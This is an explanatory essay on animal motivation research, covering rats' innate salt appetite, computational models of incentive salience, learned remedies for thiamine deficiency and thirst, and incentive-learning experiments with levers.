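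A cell that is hardly firing can't fire much less, so these recordings alone can't show whether the salt tone went from bad to good or from neutral to good. The lever experiment provides evidence of a change from bad to good, because those rats avoided the cue before they approached it.

Robinson and Berridge used another method to look at more of the brain. Nerve cells that have recently been very active make a protein called Fos, which experimenters can count afterwards. They compared four groups, 21 rats in all: rats that saw the salt lever while sodium-depleted, rats that were only depleted, rats that tasted salt while depleted, and rats with normal sodium. Rats that saw the lever while depleted had much more Fos than the normal rats in several regions:

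| Region | Increase | p |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens, front part of the inner shell | 1,700% | 0.004 |
| Ventral pallidum, front part | over 600% | 0.006 |
| Infralimbic cortex | over 550% | 0.021 |
| Ventral tegmental area | over 450% | 0.033 |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | over 333% | 0.111 |

Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. The increase in the orbitofrontal cortex didn't meet that threshold, although the paper's summary lists it with the others and Dayan and Berridge repeat the claim. Fos also rose in the core of the nucleus accumbens (p = 0.035) and the rear part of its inner shell (p = 0.039). Dividing the threshold by 7 to account for the seven comparisons would leave only the first two rows of the table significant.

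Depletion alone raised Fos less and in fewer places. It reliably raised Fos in the core of the accumbens and the infralimbic cortex, but an apparent increase of over 300% in the lateral hypothalamus was not reliable (p = 0.162). Tasting salt seemed to reduce Fos in the lateral hypothalamus and the orbitofrontal cortex compared with depletion alone, but neither reduction was reliable.

Robinson and Berridge conclude that the lever and the need for salt act together. Their Fos data support this only in part, because no group saw the salt lever while its sodium was normal. Some of the activity could be a response to a familiar lever regardless of sodium level. Tindell's recordings don't have this gap, since they include the response to the salt tone before depletion.

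The ventral tegmental area contains many of the brain's dopamine cells, but a Fos count for the whole area doesn't show which cells were active. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports recordings from dopamine cells in this area while rats tasted salt. When the rats' sodium was normal, the cells' activity fell below its resting level. After sodium depletion, it rose higher than it had for sugar. Because these rats were tasting salt, the recordings don't show whether dopamine cells also respond to a salt cue before a rat has tasted salt while depleted.

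Activity in a region doesn't prove that the behaviour depends on it. There is some further evidence for the ventral pallidum's role. Neuronline's *Adaptive Behavior Without New Learning* describes it as a primary region for reward seeking, and Chang and colleagues reported in 2017 that it plays an important role when depleted rats use cues to look for salt.

### Adjusting the stored value

Zhang and colleagues had published their formula, in which κ stands for the current need, before the lever experiment. It calculates a cue's incentive salience, the quality that makes the cue attractive and draws the animal towards it. Writing this as W(s), the two versions are

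W(s) = κr + gV(s′)

W(s) = r + log κ + gV(s′)

Here r is the learned worth of the reward paired with the cue, and g and V(s′) are the same as in the temporal-difference rule. Each kind of reward has its own κ, so a lack of sodium can change the value of the salt lever without changing the value of the sugar lever. When κ is 1, both versions give the ordinary stored value.

Zhang and colleagues simulated the second version, the one that can turn a negative value positive, with an unpleasant cue whose learned value had reached about −1.25. Setting κ to 2 adds 0.69, which leaves the cue unattractive at −0.56. Setting κ to 4 adds 1.39 and raises the value to +0.13, and setting κ to 5 raises it to +0.36. The learned value doesn't change, so once the need has passed and κ returns to 1, the cue is as unattractive as before. This roughly matches what happened when the rats' sodium recovered.

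This is less impressive than it sounds, because the modellers can choose whatever κ produces the behaviour. An experiment with sugar tested the first version better. Rats heard one cue, then a second, and then received sugar worth r. No reward goes directly with the first cue, so its incentive salience is κ × 0 + gr, which does not depend on κ. The second cue's incentive salience is κr. Amphetamine is expected to increase κ, so it should increase the response to the second cue but not the first. An ordinary stored value would not change until the rats had tasted sugar under the drug. In the ventral pallidum, both amphetamine and earlier repeated doses of it selectively increased the response to the second cue.

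### What kind of planning would work

To apply the right κ, a brain needs its record of which lever leads to salt. Dayan and Berridge point out that it must also take into account what the rat needed when it learned about the lever, because the right correction depends on both the old need and the new one. And it must separate the next reward it expects from later rewards, because κ changes only the next one. A brain that can do all this already has the essentials of a world model. Dayan and Berridge treat the formula as a useful shortcut and say that no one has yet given a full account of the calculation.

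A world model isn't enough by itself, because the rat's only memories of strong salt are bad. The planner has to predict the taste separately from its past value, then evaluate it according to the rat's current need for salt.

The simplest method Dayan and Berridge consider goes back to Pavlov. After repeated pairing, the lever might activate some of the same sensory areas of the brain as the salt itself. Whatever makes real salt attractive to a salt-depleted rat would then also act on the taste the lever evokes, which would explain why the rats licked before any salt arrived. The rat wouldn't have to mistake the lever for salt or think through a long series of events.

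A method this simple might not need the cortex. Wirsig and Grill's rats had lost most of their neocortex but could still use what they had learned about salt when a new need arose. Dayan and Berridge suggest that evolution may have built this ability into lower parts of the brain for the most basic needs. However, Wirsig and Grill had their rats press a bar, and did not test whether the rats could reverse a dislike as strong as the one for the Dead Sea solution.

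*Reward Bases* shows that a brain could produce the same result without planning at all. Its simulated rat stores a separate value for each kind of reward and multiplies each by how much the animal currently wants that kind:

V(lever) = m(salt) × V_salt(lever) + m(sugar) × V_sugar(lever) + ...

V_salt(lever) measures only how much salt tends to follow the lever, so it is positive even when the rat hates salt. After 50 pairings with one unit of salt, it would be about 0.99. If m(salt) is −1 when sodium is plentiful, the lever's value is −0.99, and if depletion changes m(salt) to +1, the value immediately becomes +0.99. The animal must inherit a system that tracks salt specifically and one that sets m(salt) from the state of the body. It never has to learn that salt comes directly after the lever.

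Some evidence counts against this account. In one experiment that *Reward Bases* discusses, animals were trained on a food cue while they were full. In later tests, their dopamine cells responded to the food but not to the cue, as if the animals had learned nothing. The paper therefore includes a version in which animals learn faster about things they currently need. If m(salt) were exactly zero during training, this version would learn nothing about the salt lever, so a later need for salt would have no learned value to act on. But the version can still explain the salt experiment, because m(salt) can be negative and the learning rule uses its square. A rat that strongly disliked salt would therefore learn about it as quickly as one that strongly wanted it.

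A buzzer that always sounded before the lever could help to decide between these accounts. Suppose that training lasts until the values settle, that g is 0.9, and that salt is worth −1 to a normal rat and +1 to a depleted one. When the depleted rat first meets the cues again, the values would be:

| Account | Lever | Buzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value only | −1 | −0.9 |
| Planning from past experience of salt | −1 | −0.9 |
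| Stored value with log κ = 2 added for the lever only | +1 | −0.9 |
| Separate stored value for salt | +1 | +0.9 |
| Planning with an inherited value for salt | +1 | +0.9 |

If a rat approached the lever but still disliked the buzzer, that would be evidence for a method that looks only one step ahead. Related experiments suggest this could happen. According to Dayan and Berridge, when a reward changes in value, responses to cues paired directly with it change readily, while responses to cues paired only with other cues change less.

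If the rat liked both, the experimenter could test whether it was planning or using a separate stored value for salt by teaching it, without sounding the buzzer, that the lever now brings sugar. A rat that plans would immediately expect sugar after the buzzer too. A rat with stored values would have to experience the buzzer followed by the lever again before the buzzer's values changed.

### Moderate and extreme saltiness

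Rats with normal sodium levels like moderately salty solutions and dislike very salty ones. Sodium-depleted rats like both but still prefer the moderate ones. This is a problem for any model in which a lack of sodium makes salt valuable in proportion to its amount. If V_salt in *Reward Bases* measures only the amount of salt, a depleted rat should prefer a lever for 9% solution to a lever for 3% solution. The model could avoid this prediction by adding another inherited value, such as one for how harsh a solution tastes, but the simulation of the lever experiment doesn't include one.

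Zhang and colleagues designed their second formula to preserve the ranking of different concentrations. For example, if a moderate solution is worth +0.2 to a normal rat and an extreme one −1, adding a log κ of 1.5 raises these values to +1.7 and +0.5 for a depleted rat. Both solutions are then attractive, and the moderate one is still better. Multiplying both values by a negative number would also make the extreme solution attractive, but it would reverse the order. The formula therefore avoids the objection, but only because it was designed to, and it doesn't explain why the brain should work this way.

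Excess sodium is unlikely to explain why the first few drops of the extreme solution are less pleasant. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) makes the general point that models have to allow for the harm of consuming too much, but a rat that had lost 2 millimoles of sodium, the amount in Rowland's experiments, could swallow about 1.3 millilitres of the 9% solution before replacing the loss.

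It seems more likely that several signals contribute to the value of salt, some reflecting the need for sodium and others the excessive strength of a solution. If the need adds the same amount to every clearly salty taste, and the penalty for strength stays the same, the sum behaves exactly like the second formula. The rats' facial expressions also fit this idea, because after depletion they showed far more pleasure at the 9% solution but still some disgust.

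Other models calculate reward from how much an outcome helps return the body to its ideal state. In *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* (2022), the model approaches or avoids salt depending on its concentration, assuming that the taste predicts how the salt will affect the body. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) uses a similar approach to model how need and taste together affect behaviour and dopamine. But as *Reward Bases* points out, such models learn one overall value for each cue, so when the need changes, the value doesn't update until the animal experiences the reward again. They can explain how a salt-depleted rat responds to salt in its mouth, but not its first approach to the lever.

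### Could the rats have generalised from earlier experience?

Nobody had monitored these rats' sodium since birth, so they may have had small shortages early in life. In Weisinger and Woods's view, rats learn to want salt from such shortages. The rats in this experiment might have learned that salty things taste better the more the body needs them, and then applied this to a much greater need and a taste much saltier than chow's.

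Even if this objection is right, a stored value for the lever can't explain what the rats did, because they had seen the lever only when they had enough sodium. Wherever their valuation of salt came from, they could apply it to the lever only by using what they had learned about which lever led to salt. The objection is instead a reason to doubt that they inherited the valuation.

Past experience does not easily explain the result, because the rats' most relevant experience was at least 50 pairings in the same cage, many of them with the same lever and the same disgusting solution. If they had ever experienced salt as a remedy, it was during mild shortages and from ordinary food. An animal that generalised from the most similar experience should have expected the salt to be disgusting again. To expect the opposite, it would have to give its current need far more weight than the cage, the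 lever and the strength of the solution. Dayan and Berridge allow that a planner with suitable rules for generalising could value an outcome it has never experienced in its present state. But a rule that let a few mild shortages outweigh so many disgusting experiences would itself need explaining, and it might have to be partly innate.

The objection is hard to dismiss, though. Mild and severe shortages probably produce some of the same bodily signals, so a rat could recognise a severe shortage as a stronger version of something familiar. The lever experiment can't rule this out, because all its rats had grown up on ordinary food.

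A better experiment would control the rats' sodium from birth. One group would eat food with no salty taste and get enough sodium through a stomach tube to prevent even small shortages. A second group would have occasional mild shortages and correct them by eating salty food. A third would have the same shortages but get sodium through the tube whenever they ate food with a distinctive, non-salty flavour such as almond. While their sodium was normal, all three groups would then learn that one lever predicted 9% salt solution and another predicted the almond flavour. Finally, the experimenters would deplete their sodium and show them the levers alone.

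If rats inherit the valuation, all three groups should approach the salt lever the first time it appears. If they learn it from mild shortages, only the second group should do so, and the third group should go to the almond lever instead. The first group might approach neither lever because growing up without shortages had disrupted the development of the appetite. The third group would help detect this, since those rats would have run short of sodium and recovered as normal, but would never have tasted salt as the remedy.

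## Vitamin B1 and water: needs whose remedy rats have to learn

Rats that run short of vitamin B1 (thiamine) can also cure themselves, but they have to learn how. In the 1930s Richter and others found that deficient rats with a choice of foods came to prefer the ones that contained the vitamin, which looked like another inherited appetite. Thirty years later the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues found that the rats had learned to dislike the food that was making them ill and would try almost anything else. SSIB's series describes this as an acquired avoidance.

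### A dislike that passes for a hunger

In an experiment published in 1966, Rodgers and Rozin kept rats on a diet without thiamine until they were deficient, then offered them the same diet next to an unfamiliar one. The rats chose the unfamiliar food, even when the experimenters had added thiamine to the old food and left it out of the new one. They returned to the old food only later. A rat that could recognise thiamine, and wanted it when deficient, would have started with the old food.

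Rozin showed the next year how strong the dislike was. Deficient rats spilled the old food out of its dish, as rats do with food made bitter with quinine, but ate new food eagerly. They kept avoiding the old food even after recovering on another diet. He later found that deficient rats offered several foods tended to eat only one at a meal and to leave a gap before the next meal, which makes it easier to tell which food had which effect.

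A stored value can explain most of this. When illness keeps following a food, that food's value falls below zero. A food the rat has never eaten starts at about zero, so the rat picks the new food whether or not it contains thiamine. If it does, the deficient rat looks as if it chose the food as a remedy.

The learning has to work across long delays, though. In most experiments an animal fails to connect two events that are more than a few seconds apart, but rats can connect a taste with an illness that starts hours later. Kalat and Rozin (1973), in *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*, asked why the connection weakens as the delay grows. They proposed that a rat treats any new taste as possibly dangerous and gradually learns that it is safe as time passes without illness. An alternative explanation is that the rat's memory of the taste fades.

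To compare the two ideas, they gave some rats a protein solution half an hour before making them ill with lithium chloride. Other rats drank it twice, four hours and half an hour before the illness. The rats that drank twice disliked the solution less. If memory of the taste fades, they should have disliked it at least as much, because the second drink would have refreshed the memory. The result was the same with sugar and, at shorter intervals, with salt. A single drink three weeks earlier still gave some protection against a later aversion, so rats don't forget a taste quickly.

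A thiamine-deficient rat benefits from an inherited dislike of illness and an inherited readiness to blame illness on what it has tasted, but neither is specific to thiamine.

### Learning which taste brings recovery

By 1967 Rozin thought that aversion to the deficient food could account for all the evidence on what thiamine-deficient rats choose. Zahorik and Maier (1969), in *Appetitive conditioning with recovery from thiamine deficiency as the unconditioned stimulus*, tested whether rats could also learn to like a taste that came with recovery. They fed 20 rats a diet without thiamine and gave 15 of them water flavoured with anise, banana or vanilla. The other five drank plain water. After 20 days the rats were drinking about half as much as at the start, a sign of deficiency. The experimenters then gave each of the 15 a second flavour and, after it had taken a few swallows, injected it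 with thiamine. They let the deficiency return and repeated the pairing until each of these rats had received four injections.

When offered all three flavours at once, the rats drank more of the one paired with recovery than of either the one paired with deficiency or the one they had never tasted. They drank similar amounts of the last two, so this experiment showed a liking for the flavour paired with recovery but no measurable aversion to the one paired with deficiency. This may be because the flavours were in liquids. Rozin, Wells and Mayer had found in 1964 that rats learned to avoid a solid food paired with deficiency, but not a liquid. Even so, Rozin's claim that aversion explained everything was too strong.

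The rats liked the recovery flavour just as much once they had recovered completely, as expected if they had stored a value for it. Stouffer and White's rats, by contrast, preferred the place associated with salt only while they needed salt. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Zahorik and Maier's rats drank only the recovery flavour during the week in which ordinary chow cured them, so they had many more chances to connect the flavour with recovery. In an earlier experiment by Garcia and colleagues, with fewer such chances, rats drank more of a recovery flavour only while they were deficient.

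In both thiamine experiments, the rats had to be ill or get better before their choices changed. Sodium-depleted rats, by contrast, lick sodium within seconds of first tasting it and approach its cue before tasting it again. Suppose an experimenter taught healthy rats that one lever predicted a food with thiamine and another a food without it, then made them thiamine-deficient for the first time by feeding them a third food. If Rozin was right, the rats would have no reason to prefer the first lever.

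Protein seems to be more like thiamine than sodium, in that rats have to learn which foods supply it. Gietzen, Nicolaidis and colleagues found that rats on a diet lacking protein, or a single essential amino acid, also came to dislike that diet and turned to new food. *Restriction of dietary protein leads to conditioned protein preference and elevated palatability* (2018) cites an experiment in which rats deficient in the amino acid lysine took about 30 minutes to start eating more of it, and longer when they had to tell it from another amino acid. The delay suggests that they were learning from lysine's effects after they swallowed it.

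### Thirsty young rats that don't go to water

Rats also have to learn that water remedies dehydration, even though it is a single substance, every rat needs it, and the body detects its absence almost from birth. *The Ontogeny of Neurochemical Systems for Control of Feeding and Drinking* (Epstein, 1984) describes tests in which Epstein and James Wirth held rat pups at a small "water fountain" that ran into their mouths. At 2 days old, pups drank more after an injection of strong salt solution drew water out of their cells. At 4 days they also drank more in response to low blood volume, and at 6 days in response to a drug that makes the kidneys release renin, the enzyme that starts the production of angiotensin. They licked and swallowed like adults and did not suck on the spout.

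When Susan Ellis and Epstein injected angiotensin into rat pups' brains, the pups drank as much milk as water until they were 8 days old, then abruptly began to drink more water than milk. *Thirst-induced anorexias and the ontogeny of thirst in the rat* gives a later age, 16 days, for thirst caused by injected renin. At either age pups still live mainly on milk, so they probably didn't learn the preference by finding that water relieves thirst.

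A pup can drink from a fountain held to its mouth without having to find water. Hall, Arnold and Myers (2000), in *The Acquisition of an Appetite*, tested water-seeking separately and found that rats of weaning age, about three weeks, do not seek water when they are dehydrated. Rats protected from early dehydration began to seek it later than usual. One pairing of water with dehydration could be enough to establish the behaviour.

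Outside the laboratory, or in an ordinary cage, hardly anyone would notice this learning. A young rat starts to eat dry food, which dehydrates it, then comes across water and drinks. After that it goes to water when thirsty, and seems to have always known how.

Myers and Hall (2001) tested the parts of this experience separately. Prior dehydration alone made no difference, and neither did prior experience with water alone. Only rats that had previously started drinking while dehydrated behaved differently the next time. They drank a larger share of their water early in the test, but no more in total. The inexperienced rats therefore did drink when dehydrated, but they were slow to start.

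In terms of the four things that could be innate, the young rat detects the need, and it probably recognises water and values it once water is in its mouth. What it lacks is the connection between being dehydrated and going to get some. The failure of water experience alone is the most telling part, because it resembles the training in the salt experiments. Krieckhaus and Wolf's rats had learned where to get sodium while they had plenty of it, and their first shortage sent them back to the bar. Young rats that have met water while they had plenty of it don't respond in the same way to their first dehydration. They first have to drink in that state, which is a case of incentive learning, or something close to it. (Adult rats need a comparable lesson before hunger or its absence changes how hard they work for sugar water.)

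Age could still account for part of the difference. The rats in the salt experiments were adults that had spent weeks or months going to food and water when they needed them. Perhaps a young rat has to learn once that a bodily need is a reason to go somewhere, and then applies this to every later need, including the need for salt. Changizi, McGehee and Hall reported in 2002 that young rats also have to learn to seek food when they are deprived of it, which fits this idea but doesn't establish it. One could test the idea by depleting newly weaned rats of sodium after they had encountered salt in a particular place but before they had ever been dehydrated or hungry.

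### Is thirst an acquired appetite?

Long before these experiments, the psychologist David Booth argued that thirst is largely an acquired appetite, in a commentary on Frederick Toates's 1979 article *Homeostasis and drinking*. The article held that a simple corrective mechanism explains how animals respond to a sudden loss of water but leaves out other influences on drinking, such as cues connected with eating. Animals do much of their drinking before they need the water. *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms* reports that after a neutral event has repeatedly accompanied a treatment that causes thirst, the event can make an animal drink even without the treatment.

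Not all of the commentators agreed. The title of one contribution to the same *Open Peer Commentary*, "Thirst is controlled by regulatory stimuli, but drinking may partly escape them", distinguishes thirst from drinking. That distinction is worth keeping because an animal could learn when and where to drink even if it never had to learn to be thirsty.

Epstein's pups are the best evidence against a strong version of Booth's view, because a 2-day-old pup that drinks more when its cells lose water has had almost no opportunity to learn. Epstein concluded that the system for adult drinking develops alongside suckling, before the animal has any use for it. He also cited a finding that pups soon drink from puddles at their feet, which is harder to dismiss than the fountain. But a pup barely has to search for a puddle underfoot, and Hall's group was studying searching. Their results support Booth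 on searching and Epstein on swallowing and the detection of thirst.

More recent evidence suggests that animals also learn part of how thirst ends. Drinking relieves thirst long before the body has absorbed the water. In *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026) used sham drinking, in which an animal drinks but the water doesn't rehydrate it. The more the animals drank, the more their thirst and the activity of nerve cells that promote it fell, and the effect lasted for tens of minutes. Licking or swallowing alone did not have this lasting effect; water had to pass through the mouth. The effect faded after repeated sham drinking, as expected if the brain had been predicting rehydration and the prediction kept failing.

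Booth (2008), in *Physiological regulation through learnt control of appetites by contingencies among signals*, complains that researchers treat learned drinking as if it were something other than regulation of the body. He has a point, because an animal that has learned to drink with its meals keeps its water level steadier than one that waits for a deficit. But the animal need not also learn to detect dehydration, and evidence from newborn pups suggests that it doesn't.

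### Why salt and not water or vitamins?

Rarity can't fully explain why rats inherit a remedy for a lack of sodium but have to learn the remedies for thirst and a lack of thiamine. It might explain the difference between sodium and water. A young rat that eats dry food is thirsty every day, so it has many chances to learn, but it can go much longer without a serious lack of sodium because, as Rowland notes, omnivores usually get enough from the mixture of foods they eat. A lack of thiamine, however, is also rare in an animal with a varied diet. It is also uncertain how rare sodium shortage was while the appetite evolved. Rowland quotes the physiologist Derek Denton's view that large areas of the planet contain very little sodium and that many land animals live with a mild shortage all the time. *The Sodium Priority Hypothesis* (2026) urges caution about such arguments, since the supply varied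 a great deal from place to place. It gives the example of a Yanomami population that added no salt to its food and kept its sodium in balance through hormones that conserve it.

The remedy must also be something a genome can specify. Sodium is a single ion with a recognisable taste, which the appetite relies on. Taste also affects how the appetite ends. Rowland describes an experiment by Wolf, Schulkin and Simson in which salt given by mouth reduced depleted rats' later drinking of salt solution more than the same amount given through a stomach tube. Salt given by tube became about as effective only after 16 hours. Thiamine is present in small amounts in many foods that have no taste in common, and Rodgers and Rozin's rats evidently didn't recognise it. It is a fairly safe inference that a shared taste allowed evolution to fix the remedy for sodium deficiency. But taste doesn't explain why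 young rats have to learn to seek water, which the mouth can identify.

The most speculative of the explanations is the harm done by failing the first time. For water, the harm may be small. As Epstein points out, pups that live on milk normally have too much water in their bodies, and they don't leave the litter until their fourth or fifth week, so a rat can have its first thirst close to its mother. Thiamine deficiency is dangerous, but it develops slowly, as the 20 days in Zahorik and Maier's experiment show, so a rat has time to try several foods. But a natural shortage of sodium also develops slowly, which counts against this explanation. Rats on a sodium-free diet for up to a week develop only a small appetite for sodium.

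A combination of the first two explanations would fit, with evolution building in the remedy when the need is too rare to learn from and one taste identifies what would meet it. Calcium fits too, if Coldwell and Tordoff's rats were using its taste when they returned to the bar that had delivered it. But it is easy to fit two factors to four cases, and nobody chose these cases to test the idea. Comparing species would be a better test. *Mechanisms of diet selection*, a 1991 review, suggests that omnivores may depend more on learning than other animals because they have more kinds of food to choose from. Meat-eaters get sodium with every meal and grazing animals often don't, so if scarcity shaped the appetite for sodium, it should be weaker in meat-eaters, even when both can taste salt equally well.

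## Lever pressing when a rat's needs change

A sodium-depleted rat that runs to the salt lever is responding to a cue. In Robinson and Berridge's experiment, the salt arrived whether or not the rat touched the lever, so the rat didn't need to know what pressing would achieve. Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and their colleagues studied rats that had to act to get food or drink. They found that a change in need often doesn't change how hard a rat works for a reward until the rat has eaten or drunk that reward in its new state.

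### Thirsty rats that don't work for sugar water

Dickinson and Dawson published the first of these experiments in 1988 and 1989, as Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) recount in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one of which produced sugar water and the other food pellets. Then they made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them when neither action produced anything. A thirsty rat ought to press more if the lever used to produce sugar water than if it used to produce pellets. The rats did this only if they had previously had both sugar water and pellets while thirsty. According to *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, these rats had both in sessions without a lever or chain, so they can't have learned there that the action was useful to a thirsty rat.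 Other rats had the same sessions while hungry and showed no preference.

Lopez and colleagues asked whether rats also need such a lesson when their thirst goes away. For six days, 32 rats alternated between a day with unlimited water and a day on which they were thirsty. Half of them tasted a new drink on the thirsty days and half on the other days. The drink was either sugar water made bitter with quinine or a lemon-flavoured solution of maltodextrin, a carbohydrate. All the rats then learned to press a lever for their drink while thirsty. Before the test, half of each group went back to unlimited water. The lever produced nothing during the 30-minute test, but in a later session it produced the drink again. The table gives the rats' presses as a percentage of those in the last training session:

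| When the rats first tasted the drink | During the test | Lever produces nothing | Lever produces the drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% | 71% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% | 77% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% | 96% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% | 85% |

Rats that were no longer thirsty pressed much less if they had tasted the drink in that state before. If they had only tasted it while thirsty, they pressed as much as ever. They pressed less once the drink came back, which showed that it was worth less to them. Each group had only eight rats, and the one reliable difference in the test was between the first group and the other three.

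Habit can't explain the persistent pressing. Rats that have practised an action for long enough keep performing it even after they learn that its outcome has lost its value. But all four groups had the same training, and one of them pressed less.

The rats might still have been reacting to the cage, which they associated with the drink, rather than to what the lever produced. So in a second experiment, 24 rats worked for both drinks in the same cage, one by pressing the lever and the other by pulling the chain. Each rat had tasted one drink while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. By the end of training, they performed the two actions almost equally often, 6.0 and 6.2 times a minute. In a test without thirst, the rats less often performed the action for the drink they had tasted while not thirsty. Rats therefore learn which action brings which drink, and they can use this knowledge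 once they know what each drink is worth to them.

Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, found a matching result when thirst increased. Rats trained with unlimited water pressed more when thirsty only if they had already tasted the drink while thirsty. In the two-lever version, which only ten rats completed, the difference was small but in the expected direction.

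Balleine had found the same pattern with hunger in 1992. Rats that had learned to press for pellets while hungry pressed just as much when they were full, unless they had previously eaten those pellets on a full stomach. Apparently, filling up on ordinary chow had not taught the rats that the pellets would also be less appealing when they were full.

The experiment closest to the salt-lever one used warmth, which also changes from bad to good. In 1979 Hendersen and Graham trained rats in a hot room to avoid a heat lamp. When they tested the rats in a cold room, where the lamp should be welcome, the rats avoided it as much as before. They avoided it less only if they had already felt the lamp's heat in the cold. Rats hardly need to learn that warmth is pleasant when they are cold, but that preference alone evidently didn't reduce their avoidance.

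### The lever and the food flap

In Balleine's 1992 experiment, the rats had to push open a flap to reach the pellets, which gave him a second measure of how much they wanted the food. The two measures gave opposite results. Rats trained hungry and tested full pressed the lever often but seldom opened the flap, while rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. None of them had eaten the pellets in the new state before, so opening the flap did not require incentive learning.

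The flap may have smelled of food, or opening it may be a more natural act for a rat than pressing a lever. Balleine and three colleagues tested these possibilities in 1995. When the researchers removed the flap, the rats adjusted their lever pressing at once. The researchers also trained rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pressing the lever and then pulling the chain, to get a pellet. After the rats filled up on chow, they performed the second action less but the first as often as before. Eating pellets while full reduced the first action too, and had no further effect on the second.

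Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, repeated this with illness in place of a full stomach. Sixteen thirsty rats pressed a lever and pulled a chain to get sugar water. Half had to press the lever first, and the other half had to pull the chain first. Right after their only session with sugar water, eight rats received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to give them much of an aversion to the sugar. The next day, with no sugar water available, the rats injected right after the session performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first action just as often. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar water again after the illness cut back on the first action as well.

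Half of the rats had the opposite order, so the difference can't come from the lever or the chain. It depends on how close the action is to the reward. Tasting the sugar water again reduced the first action, so the rats must have known that this action was a step towards the sugar water.

An action's place in the sequence leading to food may also explain some contrary results. In experiments published in 1992 and 1994, Rescorla made one of two rewards disgusting to rats by pairing it with illness. The rats then did less of the action that earned that reward, without having tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues point out that Rescorla's rats could reach the food without opening a flap, so pressing the lever was their last action before getting it.

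It is less clear why the last action is special, and Balleine and colleagues consider two explanations. In the first, the rat links the last action to the reward's most striking features, such as its taste, and an earlier action to vaguer ones. Illness mostly makes the rat dislike the striking features, and it has to taste the reward again before its dislike spreads to the vaguer ones. In the second, rats have two separate systems. A Pavlovian system responds to cues and strengthens actions close to the reward, and an instrumental system controls earlier actions using values the rat has learned by consuming the reward.

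Two findings suggest that the systems are separate. Corbit and Balleine reported in 2003 that a cue the rats had learned to associate with a reward increased the last action before the reward but not the action before that. Corbit, Muir and Balleine had already found that after damage to the shell, the outer part of the nucleus accumbens, cues no longer increased pressing, but rats still worked less for a food they had just eaten their fill of. Damage to the core had the opposite effects. In the salt-lever experiment, the activity marker Fos increased most in the shell, as expected if the rats were using the Pavlovian system. This is only weak evidence, because Fos also increased in the core.

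Choosing a place seems to follow the same pattern as using the flap and the salt lever. In a 1996 experiment by Perks and Clifton, rats preferred a place where they had found food when they were hungry, and when they were thirsty they preferred one where they had found something to drink, whether or not they had ever consumed that food or drink in that state. Similarly, Stouffer and White's rats went to the salt compartment during their first sodium shortage.

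### Dilute sugar water

Not every experiment with levers found that rats need incentive learning. Shipley and Colwill (1996) trained hungry rats to perform one action for food pellets and another for an 8% sugar solution. When thirsty, the rats immediately preferred the action that had earned the sugar solution. Giving them the solution while they were thirsty before the test did not strengthen the preference.

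Lopez and Paredes-Olay suggest that the rats treated such a weak solution much like water. Drinking water in their home cages had given the rats many chances to learn that water is good when they are thirsty, and they could have applied that to the sugar water. Lopez's own experiments used a 20% solution with added quinine, which presumably tastes less like water.

This explanation fits what Hall's group found about thirst. If young rats have to drink while dehydrated before they will go to water, then the value an adult rat places on water is at least partly learned, and the rat could extend some of that value to similar drinks. But the explanation was made after the fact, and it doesn't fit well with Balleine's pellet results. If rats generalise from water to dilute sugar water, we might expect them to generalise from chow to pellets too. An experimenter could test the explanation by training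 groups of rats with different strengths of sugar water. If the explanation is right, the preference should weaken as the solution becomes less like water.

Another apparent exception has a simpler explanation. Dickinson's group trained thirsty rats to get sugar water by one action and salt water by another. When the rats were hungry, they favoured the sugar-water action without separate training. But thirsty rats eat less, so they are usually somewhat hungry too. The rats could therefore have learned during the original training what sugar water is worth when they are hungry. Hunger doesn't make rats thirsty in the same way if they have water to drink, so training them while hungry teaches them nothing about thirst.

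### Salt at the lever

So far the rewards have been food, drinks and warmth. Sodium may be an exception, since rats inherit a link between the need for it and its taste, and Krieckhaus and Wolf's rats pressed for it during their first shortage. In 1983, Dickinson and Nicholas tested this by training thirsty rats, as in the earlier experiment, and depleting them of sodium for the first time before the test. The depleted rats pressed the lever more if they had received salt solution during training, but it made no difference whether the salt had come from pressing the lever or from something else.

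The result makes more sense if the rats had come to associate the cage with salt than if they were pressing in order to get it. Rats pressing to get salt should have pressed more if they had got salt from the lever than if they had got it some other way. A depleted rat put back into the cage would expect the taste of salt. Because it now needs salt, this expectation would excite it and make it do more of whatever it had learned to do there. In *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, Dickinson and Balleine (1994) treat this as one of two ways in which needs control actions, the other being incentive learning. In the first, cues associated with an outcome affect how vigorously an animal acts, depending on whether the outcome is relevant to its present need, even if the animal has never experienced the outcome in that need state.

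The arousal must be specific to salt, because depleted rats that had received only other drinks pressed less. It is "general" only in that it doesn't favour the action that used to produce the salt.

This limits what Krieckhaus and Wolf's experiment shows. Each rat had one bar and one drink, so a rat that got sodium from the bar also got it in that cage. Their result is still evidence of latent learning about sodium, but it doesn't show that the rats pressed the bar to get salt. The same is true of Coldwell and Tordoff's result with calcium.

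Later experiments by Dickinson's group gave the arousal explanation some further support. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for either a sodium or a potassium solution. For some rats, the lever delivered the solution after a certain number of presses, so pressing faster produced more of it. For others, it delivered the solution at the first press after a certain time, so extra presses produced little more. When tested with a sodium appetite, the sodium-trained rats pressed more than the potassium-trained ones by a similar margin under both arrangements. In earlier work, rats trained under the second arrangement kept pressing for a reward after it had become disgusting, as if they weren't considering what the lever produced. If a need for salt makes even such rats press more, it probably doesn't work through knowledge of what the lever produces. However, Lopez and colleagues also used the second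 arrangement, and their rats did use that knowledge, so the comparison isn't decisive.

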